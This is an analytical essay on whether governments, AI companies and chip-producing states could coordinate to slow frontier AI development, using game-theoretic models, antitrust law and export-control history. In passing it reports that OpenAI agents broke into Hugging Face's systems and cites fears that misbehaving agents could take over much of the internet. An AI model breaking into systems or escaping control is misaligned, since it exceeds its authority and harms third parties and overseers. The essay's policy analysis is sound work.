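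The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. Neither Chinese account mentions this. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The Chinese accounts of Shenzhen do not mention one, and neither government appears to have announced one by 5 December. The presidents discussed AI in person, but this does not replace a meeting of officials who could work through the details.

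### Which steps cost anything?

None of these steps requires either country to exercise restraint in developing AI.

| Step | What it asks of each country | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | To exchange views | Officials' time |
| Incident channel | To warn the other of serious incidents | Little, until a country reports something it would rather hide |
| Humans in military decisions | To start no major operation without one | Perhaps some speed in war, but there is no public text or means of checking |
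| Action plan | To draft a plan for the whole relationship | Nothing yet |

The trade agreements from the same September summit were more concrete, which suggests that the two countries can exchange costly promises when they want to. They arranged reciprocal tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, and the White House said China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028 (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

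On AI, the burdens have been ones that one country imposes on the other, rather than sacrifices that both make. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which may slow Chinese developers.

Talk can still help two countries that would each restrain AI development if they expected the other to. But the economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player that benefits from the other's cooperation, whatever it plans to do itself, will promise to cooperate either way. Its promise therefore carries no information. The government of a country developing AI is in that position, because its rival's restraint makes it safer even if it intends to race.

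The incident channel could become more informative than the speeches. A government interested only in appearances would be reluctant to privately report an accident like the escape of OpenAI's agents before it became public, because the report would expose a weakness in its country's laboratories.

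## Do the leading AI companies form a profitable coalition?

AI companies, like governments, could form a coalition. The companies train the models, and in September 2026 the heads of several of them said that AI development should slow down. If they could arrange a slowdown among themselves, it would not have to wait for the US and Chinese governments.

Companies have less to lose from a catastrophe than governments do. A government can count the harm to its whole population, while a company's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. The case for a coalition of companies is therefore strongest if restraint would be worthwhile even for companies that cared only about profit.

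### Two companies and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two such companies. Each chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Both companies are safe while they stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the danger may grow the further above it they go. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

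Until then, each company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, so safety advances half as fast as a racing company's capability. Racing raises a company's own profit at a rate of 2 per unit of time and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. If both race, each company's profit grows at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If both pace themselves to stay exactly at the threshold, each company's profit grows at half that rate, or 0.5.

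Fudenberg and Koh reduce the danger to one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the actual danger. Two cutoffs then decide what happens:

- Pacing together is better than racing together if the effective hazard is above (1 − g) × (own gain − harm from the rival) = 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5.
- Slowing down is better for a leader whose rival always races if the effective hazard is above (1 − g) × own gain = 0.5 × 2 = 1.0.

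The second cutoff is higher because a company that slows down alone gives up its own growth and still suffers harm from its rival's growth. If both slow down, each avoids some of that harm.

| Effective hazard | What the companies do | Smallest profitable coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Permanent pacing cannot last | None |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects | Both companies |
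| Above 1.0 | A leader slows down even if its rival races | The leader alone, while it leads |

Below 0.5, either company would gain by abandoning a pacing arrangement and racing forever. Both companies earn more when both race than when both pace themselves, so this is not a prisoners' dilemma. Neither would have a reason to want a coalition, even if the public might.

When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1.0, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither company would gain by changing course alone. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3. For two companies level at the threshold, pacing forever is worth 0.400 per unit of current profit and racing forever is worth 0.345, so pacing makes each company about 16% more valuable. But if one company has a small lead over a rival that never slows down, it would get 0.3448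 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival caught up. It therefore races, although slowing down would lower its value by only 1.5%.

Above 1.0, racing by both companies is no longer an equilibrium. A leader gains by keeping to the threshold for a while, even if its rival races, because avoiding the danger is worth more than the lead it gives up. So k is effectively 1, but only until the rival overtakes the leader. After that, the danger depends on the rival's capability, and the first company can't reduce it by holding back.

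### How dangerous would racing have to be?

The model's unit of time can be any length. If it is ten years, the two companies' profits grow by 10% a year when both race and 5% when both pace. The two cutoffs are then disaster rates of 5% and 10% a year. When the danger above the threshold is constant, the first cutoff equals the annual profit growth that the companies give up by pacing.

If racing added 30 percentage points a year to profit growth, companies that cared only about profit would prefer to race unless it brought disaster at a rate of more than 30% a year. Few people who worry about AI would accept a risk just below that level.

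Companies that are already above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and their deployed models remain dangerous in the meantime. Pacing can also fail if both companies are so far above the threshold that they would rather keep racing than wait. Amodei and other executives who call for a slowdown believe that capabilities are already outrunning safety, so this limit may matter more than the two cutoffs.

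### Hidden models

Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how far ahead they are. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company sees the other's new models only after a fixed delay. A company that claims to be pacing can race in secret during that delay, and by the time its rival responds, the company has a lead that the rival cannot erase.

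Pacing still fails below the first cutoff, however short the delay, and survives above the second, however long the delay. Between the two cutoffs, it survives only if the delay is short enough. The table applies their formulas to the ten-year version of the example, assuming that the danger is constant above the threshold and that profits are discounted at 30% a year. The last column covers companies already above the threshold, with no hidden models.

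| Disaster rate when racing | Longest hidden delay at which pacing survives | Longest wait for safety to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | None | None |
| 6% a year | 11 months | 4½ months |
| 7% a year | 2 years | 8 months |
| 8% a year | 3½ years | 1 year |
| 9% a year | 6 years | 15 months |
| 10% a year | No limit | 18 months |

The limits are tighter in a faster industry. If every rate, including the discount rate, were five times as high, companies facing a disaster rate of 30% a year could tolerate a hidden delay of only two months.

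Hidden progress creates a prisoners' dilemma, in which both companies may be better off pacing but each would gain by racing in secret. In the model, this dilemma doesn't arise if each company can see the other's progress immediately, because if one speeds up, the other responds at once and prevents a lasting lead.

AI companies keep some models hidden indefinitely. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Without the accident, OpenAI's rivals might never have learned of it. The coalition model assumes that hidden systems bring neither profit nor danger until a company deploys them, but the accident shows that they can be dangerous earlier. Developers can also use an unreleased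 system to speed up their own research, so they probably have more reason for secrecy than the table suggests.

### What the model leaves out

The model has only two companies, and no others can enter. Because the danger depends on the most capable company, a third company that reached the frontier and kept racing would make the other two's restraint useless. Restraint is therefore a weakest-link good among companies able to lead.

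The model also treats the speed of safety progress as fixed, so companies cannot improve their position by spending more on alignment. If they could raise g from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A company could therefore make its rivals more willing to pace by publishing good safety methods. This is more hopeful than anything in the basic result because the rivals wouldn't have to promise anything first.

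Finally, a disaster in the model ends both companies' profits, whichever caused it. A real accident might instead close one company and send its customers to the other. A company that expected to be the survivor would have less reason to hold back.

### From a statement to a plan

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. According to Nolan, the early signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. The statement says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

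The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of them wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. In coalition terms, they were asking for a way for companies to make conditional promises, under which each would slow down if it could check that the others had too.

The signatories also said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone, Axios reported. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. He also said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, which shows that a company will stop briefly on its own when the danger is internal.

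Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment research.

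His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

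Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and alone. The second step is the coalition of companies, and Amodei did not commit Anthropic to slowing down if the others refused.

The replies came within days. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, agreed that development needed to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also voiced support.

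This agreement rules out one possible obstacle, the belief by each leader that the others would never consider slowing down. It is weak evidence of anything more, because a company, like a government, has reason to praise its rivals' restraint even if it plans to keep racing.

### Can evaluators make pacing visible?

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay before rivals learn about a new model, and give the example of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, ABC News reported. A company would gain little from a secret burst of progress if its rivals soon learned about it.

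But evaluators can do this only if they are free to tell others what they find. In Amodei's plan, evaluators check whether a company is following its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods. None of these tasks necessarily involves telling OpenAI how capable Anthropic's next model is. A company might let evaluators look for misbehaving models but refuse to let them publish how capable its models are, which its rivals would need to know.

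The technology critic Dave Karpf objects instead to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that those supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power.

Karpf is right about enforcing safety practices, where a company that fails an inspection may lose nothing. Pacing is somewhat different because rivals can penalize a violation themselves by racing again. In the middle range of the model, that threat is enough to keep both companies in compliance. Below the first cutoff, the threat doesn't work because the companies would be happy to race, so a government fine would be the only deterrent left.

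### What have the companies committed themselves to?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and the Center for AI Safety later criticized it for doing so. The change fits the middle range of the model, where a company gains by pacing only if its rivals do the same. Keeping the commitments might also have made it easier for rivals to speed up. But a company that drops a promise because it has become burdensome gives its rivals less reason to believe the next one.

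Since September, Anthropic has nonetheless taken on some burdens alone. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, that the company's embedded evaluators have begun work. Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and was not responding to any incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

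Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company gives up sales but can keep building and using better models internally. If rivals cannot tell how advanced those models are, the pause might even make pacing harder to sustain.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it internally for research to make later models more capable. Lotz reports that this is an experiment and that Amodei considers it a small first step towards a speed limit. If such a model appeared every four months, the wait would apply about 11% of the time, and researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

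These steps are small compared with the speed of development. In early November, an independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Even if the six-week delay had stopped all progress, a company moving at double speed for the other 46 weeks would still advance 77% further than the year before.

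OpenAI promised to accept evaluators, and said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was telling investors about a potential market worth $30 trillion. Shareholders who bought in expecting that growth may accept a six-week delay more readily than years at half speed.

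The broadest commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. At the end of September, six companies signed this voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though the government was considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories can meet those terms without slowing down.

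### A private reward for restraint

Amodei believes that responsible companies can get others to follow their example without an agreement, which he calls a "race to the top". In his November essay, he describes asking new employees who had turned down other companies to tell those companies that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

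Better recruits are a version of Olson's separate reward for individual contributors. They go only to the company that adopts the practice, so they reduce its net loss from restraint. In the five-actor example, a reward worth 1.0 would let A break even when it holds back alone.

Leading by example probably works best for practices that are cheap and easy to see, such as publishing a risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some job applicants praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. A company that spent years behind its rivals would also have trouble recruiting researchers who want to work on the best models. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic has more influence over other companies when it leads, so the strategy gives it a reason to race, which makes them race too. Amodei acknowledges the tension but says a company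 can still lead by example from second place, though less powerfully.

### How many companies would it take?

About ten companies are at or near the frontier, and roughly half are Chinese. Suppose the five American companies joined a coalition and the five Chinese ones did not. Suppose also that, as in the earlier ten-developer example, each company would lose 100 in a catastrophe and 3.5 by holding back.

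If each racing developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, each of the five American companies comes out 1.2 ahead. At 10%, each comes out about 21 ahead, but there is still a 41% chance that one of the Chinese companies causes a catastrophe. At 50%, the five American companies' restraint is worth only 3.0 to each of them, slightly less than each gives up, so they need one Chinese company to join.

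These figures leave out the race payoff, which matters more to companies than to countries because customers can quickly switch chatbots. If only Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, much of their business could go to Google. For commercial reasons alone, a first coalition would probably need every company at the frontier, at least three and perhaps four.

The followers would not have to join at the start. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a company that is behind races until it catches up, and both companies pace only after that. Three or four leaders could therefore begin alone and lose nothing to a follower still months behind, but they would need its cooperation once it caught up. Open models are roughly two to ten months behind, so the leaders would have about that long to recruit Moonshot, Alibaba and the rest, or to persuade the Chinese government to restrain them.

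Some likely outsiders are American. Amazon, which publishes the weights of its Ergo model, is not among the six companies that Open Magazine lists at the White House meeting on the accord. People who download such weights would be outsiders too. A pact among today's leaders also would not bind companies that do not exist yet. Researchers impatient with pacing could leave to start one, and investors would have a reason to fund it, because rivals that had agreed to go slowly would be easier to catch.

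### Do companies bear enough of the loss?

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and restraint would cost it 6% of that, or $60 billion. If restraint removed a 5% chance of a disaster that would wipe the company out, it would be worth $50 billion to the shareholders, so they would reject it. If the same disaster also did $100 trillion of damage to everyone else, which is less than a year of the world's economic output, restraint would be worth another $5 trillion to the public. The company would still reject restraint, even though the total benefit far exceeds the cost, because its shareholders would receive only about 1% of that benefit.

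Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies care only about their own lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted losses to society. In their worked example, slowing down while a rival races costs the leader just 1.5% of its value, so a leader that gave even modest weight to the public's losses might slow down.

Courts can give companies more reason to prevent harm by making them pay for the harm they cause. Amodei wants any new federal law to leave existing liability in place, so that a company that fails to take reasonable care pays for the damage even if it followed the safety rules. Mowshowitz agrees, but both think liability is not enough. Liability works best for accidents that a company can survive and pay for. If a $1 trillion judgment would bankrupt a company, it has nothing more to lose from a disaster a hundred times larger, and a large enough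 catastrophe may leave no courts to hear the case.

The people who run the companies may care more about preventing a global catastrophe than their shareholders do, since one could kill them and their families. That could explain why so many employees signed a statement that might cost their employers money. This personal stake offers less protection at a company whose leaders think the danger is remote or that only their rivals are careless.

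### Could a pacing agreement be illegal?

Under American antitrust law, agreements between competitors to limit output are suspect because they usually raise prices. A safety motive is a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe construction, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

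The suspicion also makes economic sense. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company gains more from its own progress than it loses from its rival's, so both would prefer to race if AI posed no danger. If the opposite were true, the companies would earn more by slowing down together even if AI were safe. Their pact would then be an ordinary cartel, and an outsider could not easily tell which case applied. In either case, the companies would save a great deal of money on computing power.

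Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Altman said that companies could begin work on safety without a waiver. The Associated Press reported that a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

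Public statements in favour of the same policy do not by themselves prove that companies have agreed on anything, and American law generally protects competitors that jointly ask the government for regulation. But the lawsuit could still discourage the conversations that a coalition needs. The promise "We will slow down if you do" would get the companies to stop racing, but a plaintiff would look for that kind of promise as evidence of an agreement.

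Critics of the industry oppose the waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for the talks. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance would help companies learn what they can safely discuss, such as test methods or security against theft. It would not necessarily stop private lawsuits like the one in September, because a regulator's promise not to sue does not bind anyone else. An exemption from Congress could stop them, but it might also shelter agreements that have little to do with safety.

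The companies may be able to pace development without any agreement. In the model, each company keeps to the safety threshold without a contract, as long as it sees the other doing so. Antitrust law usually allows a company to respond on its own to what its rivals do in public. Each company could therefore announce its own limits and let evaluators publish whether it had kept to them. Exchanging the same information privately would be legally riskier, because courts can treat it as evidence of a secret agreement.

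## Could the states that control chip production enforce a coalition?

Any company or government that refuses to slow down still needs advanced chips. Nearly all advanced chips depend on firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. These are chokepoint states because each has firms that control a production step that others cannot soon replace.

Of the states that control chip production, only the United States has companies at the frontier of AI, so the others have little AI development to restrain. But they could help enforce a coalition by selling chips only to countries that restrain their AI development.

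### How a club makes joining pay

In the five-actor example, C, D and E benefit from the safety that A and B provide. A club tries to end this free-riding by withholding something valuable from outsiders. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) adds that every member must gain after paying its dues, that excluding or penalising outsiders must cost members little, and that no member should want to leave.

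If A and B hold back, C gets 4.0 by staying out and only 1.0 by joining. A penalty of more than 3.0 would therefore bring C in, and one of 3.4 would also bring in D and E, leaving no state to punish. But a penalty works even when the extra restraint sacrifices more than it gains, as it does in this example.

Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a tariff on all imports from nonmembers. The table shows his estimates for the United States, in billions of dollars a year, assuming the carbon price is $25 a ton and the other rich countries have joined.

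| Tariff on outsiders | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

In his model of 15 regions, none joins the climate club without a tariff on non-members. At a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff secures all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff secures nearly all of them. At $100, most countries would rather pay even a fairly high tariff than cut their emissions. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour, 2025) estimates that a climate club could achieve 33–68% of what ideal worldwide carbon pricing would.

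Punishing a free rider usually hurts the punisher. Nordhaus's tariff avoids this problem because a country gains from putting a small tariff on its imports, but a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sale. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and China has already retaliated over chips.

The Montreal Protocol is a closer model. It bans members from trading ozone-destroying chemicals, and products that contain them, with outsiders. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. Outsiders believed the threat because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without a ban, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty. Rich members also paid poorer ones to comply, contributing about $2.3 billion by 2007. Barrett warns that harsher trade penalties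 could start a trade war.

An embargo on chips, like the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, would directly limit the harm outsiders can do. Suppose the race payoff in the five-actor example is 5, so that A and B each lose 0.5 by holding back as a pair. If an embargo by the chokepoint states halved the outsiders' share of the race and of the risk, from 20% to 10%, A and B would each gain 0.5, and the embargo would help them as much as C would by joining.

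### Who makes the chips?

**Design.** Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google, Amazon and Huawei design their own. American companies dominate the software for laying out a chip's circuits. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that the design stage is hard to replace because the software, the engineers' skills and the factory's specifications must fit together.

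**Lithography.** The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. According to Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a laser in these machines heats droplets of tin to 220,000 degrees Celsius to produce the light, and mirrors direct it onto the silicon. Only the German company Zeiss can make the mirrors. ASML's American subsidiary Cymer builds the light source with a laser from the German firm Trumpf.

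**Equipment and materials.** Japanese firms make much of the other equipment and most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography requires. The five companies that produce 90% of silicon wafers also include Japanese firms.

**Fabrication.** TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI processors, mostly in Taiwan. It also dominates the packaging that joins processors to memory, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no alternative of comparable scale or quality.

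**Memory.** AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce it in quantity, and the largest has about 57% of the market.

| Step | Largest share | States that could close it | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 86%, Nvidia | United States | 2–5 years |
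| Design software | Most, American firms | United States | 5–10 years |
| EUV lithography | 100%, ASML | Netherlands, Germany or United States | 10–20 years |
| Photoresist | Most, Japanese firms | Japan | 3–10 years |
| Fabrication | About 90%, TSMC | Taiwan | 4–8 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57%, one firm | South Korea and United States together | 3–6 years |

The times are rough guesses based on how long similar projects have taken. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in 2020 and began production there in late 2024, using methods it had already mastered. ASML began investing in EUV in the 1990s, and chips made with the technology first sold in large numbers about 20 years later.

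A follower may be faster because it knows the method works. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine. The machine produced EUV light but had not made working chips, which people close to the project thought was realistic by 2030.

Using a chokepoint also encourages others to replace it. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea. South Korean companies found other suppliers and began making some of the materials themselves, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

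### How few states could cut off the supply?

Making an advanced chip requires every step in the table, so blocking any one of them stops production. A single state could therefore be enough to enforce a coalition, depending on how quickly the embargo has to work.

Taiwan could cut off most new AI chips within months. Samsung and Intel could take over some of the work, but they would need years and more EUV machines to replace TSMC. If the Netherlands stopped selling those machines, existing factories would keep running, so the effect on chip supply would build up over years. Withdrawing ASML's engineers and spare parts would affect those factories sooner.

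Taiwan and the Netherlands together are probably the smallest group that could deny new frontier-scale computing power for long. Taiwan would cut off most of the chip supply, and the Netherlands would stop anyone from equipping replacement factories. If South Korea joined them, the main remaining suppliers of advanced processors and memory would be two American companies, Intel and Micron, and TSMC's factory in Arizona.

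That gives the United States nearly a veto. It could supply a limited number of chips from its own territory, cut off the light sources that ASML needs, and pressure Taiwan, which relies on it for protection. Japan and Germany could each block a step in chip production on their own, but neither could prevent an embargo by refusing to join, because their suppliers cannot replace TSMC or ASML.

### Would the chokepoint states gain?

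ASML's sales in 2024 were about €28 billion, or roughly 2.5% of Dutch national income. Suppose the Dutch government believed that a catastrophe would cost the country 20 years of income and that a complete export ban would cut the chance of one from 5% to 2.5%. The ban would then be worth half a year's national income, or about 20 years of ASML's sales.

TSMC's sales equal more than a tenth of Taiwan's national income. On the same assumptions, Taiwan could stop those sales for about four years before the loss outweighed the benefit. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.38%. If that were the chance of catastrophe and a ban halved it, the limit would be about four months for Taiwan and a year and a half for the Netherlands.

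Retaliation could cost far more than lost sales. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that by May 2025, China had answered American chip controls with bans on exports of critical minerals and rare earths. That October, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories. Carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its takeover order in November.

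Taiwan faces the greatest risk. If an embargo ended American protection of the island and raised the chance of an equally costly war by 2.5 percentage points, the benefit would disappear. But supplying only one side is also dangerous. The Cairo Review argues that if Beijing thought American companies were close to building human-level AI with Taiwanese chips, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered.

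The chokepoint states also have an incentive to free-ride on each other. If Taiwan's refusal to sell chips is enough, the Netherlands would rather keep selling chipmaking machines, and Samsung and Intel would gladly take TSMC's customers. Each state would prefer another to start the embargo, as in the game of chicken.

### What have they used their control for?

The Netherlands and Japan have already restricted exports at American request, though not for AI safety. In October 2022, the United States limited sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and asked its allies to do the same. The Netherlands and Japan introduced controls in 2023 that targeted China without naming it, according to War on the Rocks.

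The Dutch controls covered ASML's most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type than the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which China had never been able to buy. Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the negotiations and concluded that the Netherlands would not have acted when it did without American pressure. One former American official said the Dutch acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

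ASML also kept shipping under temporary licences. It reportedly sent 21 of the older machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November, and the Dutch government revoked some of the licences the following January. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% to 29% in a year. A coalition that announces an embargo months in advance gives its targets the same chance to stockpile.

These controls were meant to keep China behind. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told the US Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important factor that could let China close the gap. The controls do not require American companies to restrain anything. According to CEPA, a think tank, Washington has since allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China for a 25% fee. This makes it harder to ask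 allies to give up their own sales.

Pax Silica, a declaration that the US State Department launched in December 2025, has a broader membership but a similar purpose. Seven countries, including Japan and South Korea, initially signed the non-binding text, according to Tom's Hardware. It is meant to reduce reliance on China and secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power.

The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026, during a dispute over American limits on ASML's exports (IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026)). The European Union joined later that month after France dropped its opposition, and there are now at least 24 signatories, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Before the EU joined, the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano listed Taiwan as having only guest status.

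Pax Silica shows that most of the chokepoint states can work together under American leadership. But it aims to keep chips flowing among its members, which is almost the opposite of withholding them from anyone who races. Brookings describes a draft American letter that would forbid signatories from joining other initiatives with conflicting expectations. If the United States sent it, a separate AI safety coalition might count as a conflicting initiative.

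### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes turning this control into a safety club led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes.
- They would share the benefits of safe AI, especially with poorer countries. This could mean cash, cheap access to models or help adapting them to local needs.
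- They would keep dangerous AI out of the hands of outsiders, partly by controlling exports of chips and access to cloud computing.

A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to advanced chips and AI models. The plan therefore uses both transfers and penalties, much like the Montreal Protocol. Members would monitor large data centres and check one another's compliance. Most AI development would be unaffected.

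O'Keefe names several weaknesses. Chips have many more harmless uses than enriched uranium, so withholding them does more collateral damage. Governments may regulate private companies but regulate their own military projects less strictly. Generous benefits could also backfire if a country took the chips and then left the coalition.

The promised benefits also have to be believable. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could offer money, access to its models, or protection to supply-chain states such as Taiwan. But it warns that very advanced AI might eventually let the United States break its promises with few consequences, in which case a chokepoint state would have given up its bargaining power for nothing.

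Other proposals use the same leverage for coalitions with different members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes withholding the best chips from "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers by leaving them unregulated. MIRI's proposed agreement, to be led by the United States and China, would give members access to shared computing clusters for useful work and ban imports of AI services from non-members.

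If the United States and China both joined, penalties would only have to work on countries with far less computing power. In O'Keefe's version, China may start outside the coalition, and the strongest member, the United States, is also home to most of the leading AI companies. If the United States broke the rules, its allies would have to decide whether to expel the country that protects them.

### What would an embargo miss?

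An embargo on new chips leaves existing ones running. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments can track new chips much more easily than those already sold, because few factories make them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a small cluster. An embargo can therefore delay the next dangerous model far more effectively than it can contain one that already exists. MIRI points out that chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's supply would eventually shrink.

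Smuggling further weakens an embargo and leaves inspectors few records to follow. Secret production is a smaller worry for now because, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, nobody could build a hidden factory for frontier chips with today's technology.

China is also building its own supply chain. Without EUV, its factories must print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and ruins more chips. Chhabra said in late 2025 that the best American designs were about four times as capable as China's best domestic chips, and that production was probably about a hundred times as large.

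Huawei still depends on foreign memory chips, so South Korea's cooperation may matter as much in the next few years as the Netherlands' does in the longer run. But an embargo also gives China a stronger reason to finish building its own chip supply chain. If that supply chain could match the West's, the club would lose its power over China. It could also lose its power over other outsiders, since China could sell them chips.

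Better algorithms could make an embargo obsolete sooner. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose an embargo left an outsider with a hundredth of the computing power it needed to train today's best model. The outsider could train an equally capable model after about four years at the slow rate, or little more than one year at the fast rate. Barnett concludes that any pause longer than a few months would probably need limits on some AI research as well as on chips.

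### Could middle powers restrain both superpowers?

Some proposals call for the other chokepoint states to use their leverage on the United States as well as China. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that countries such as Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom trade their support for guaranteed access to American AI. If the United States refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. If the United States later seemed about to dominate the world, they would demand a slowdown.

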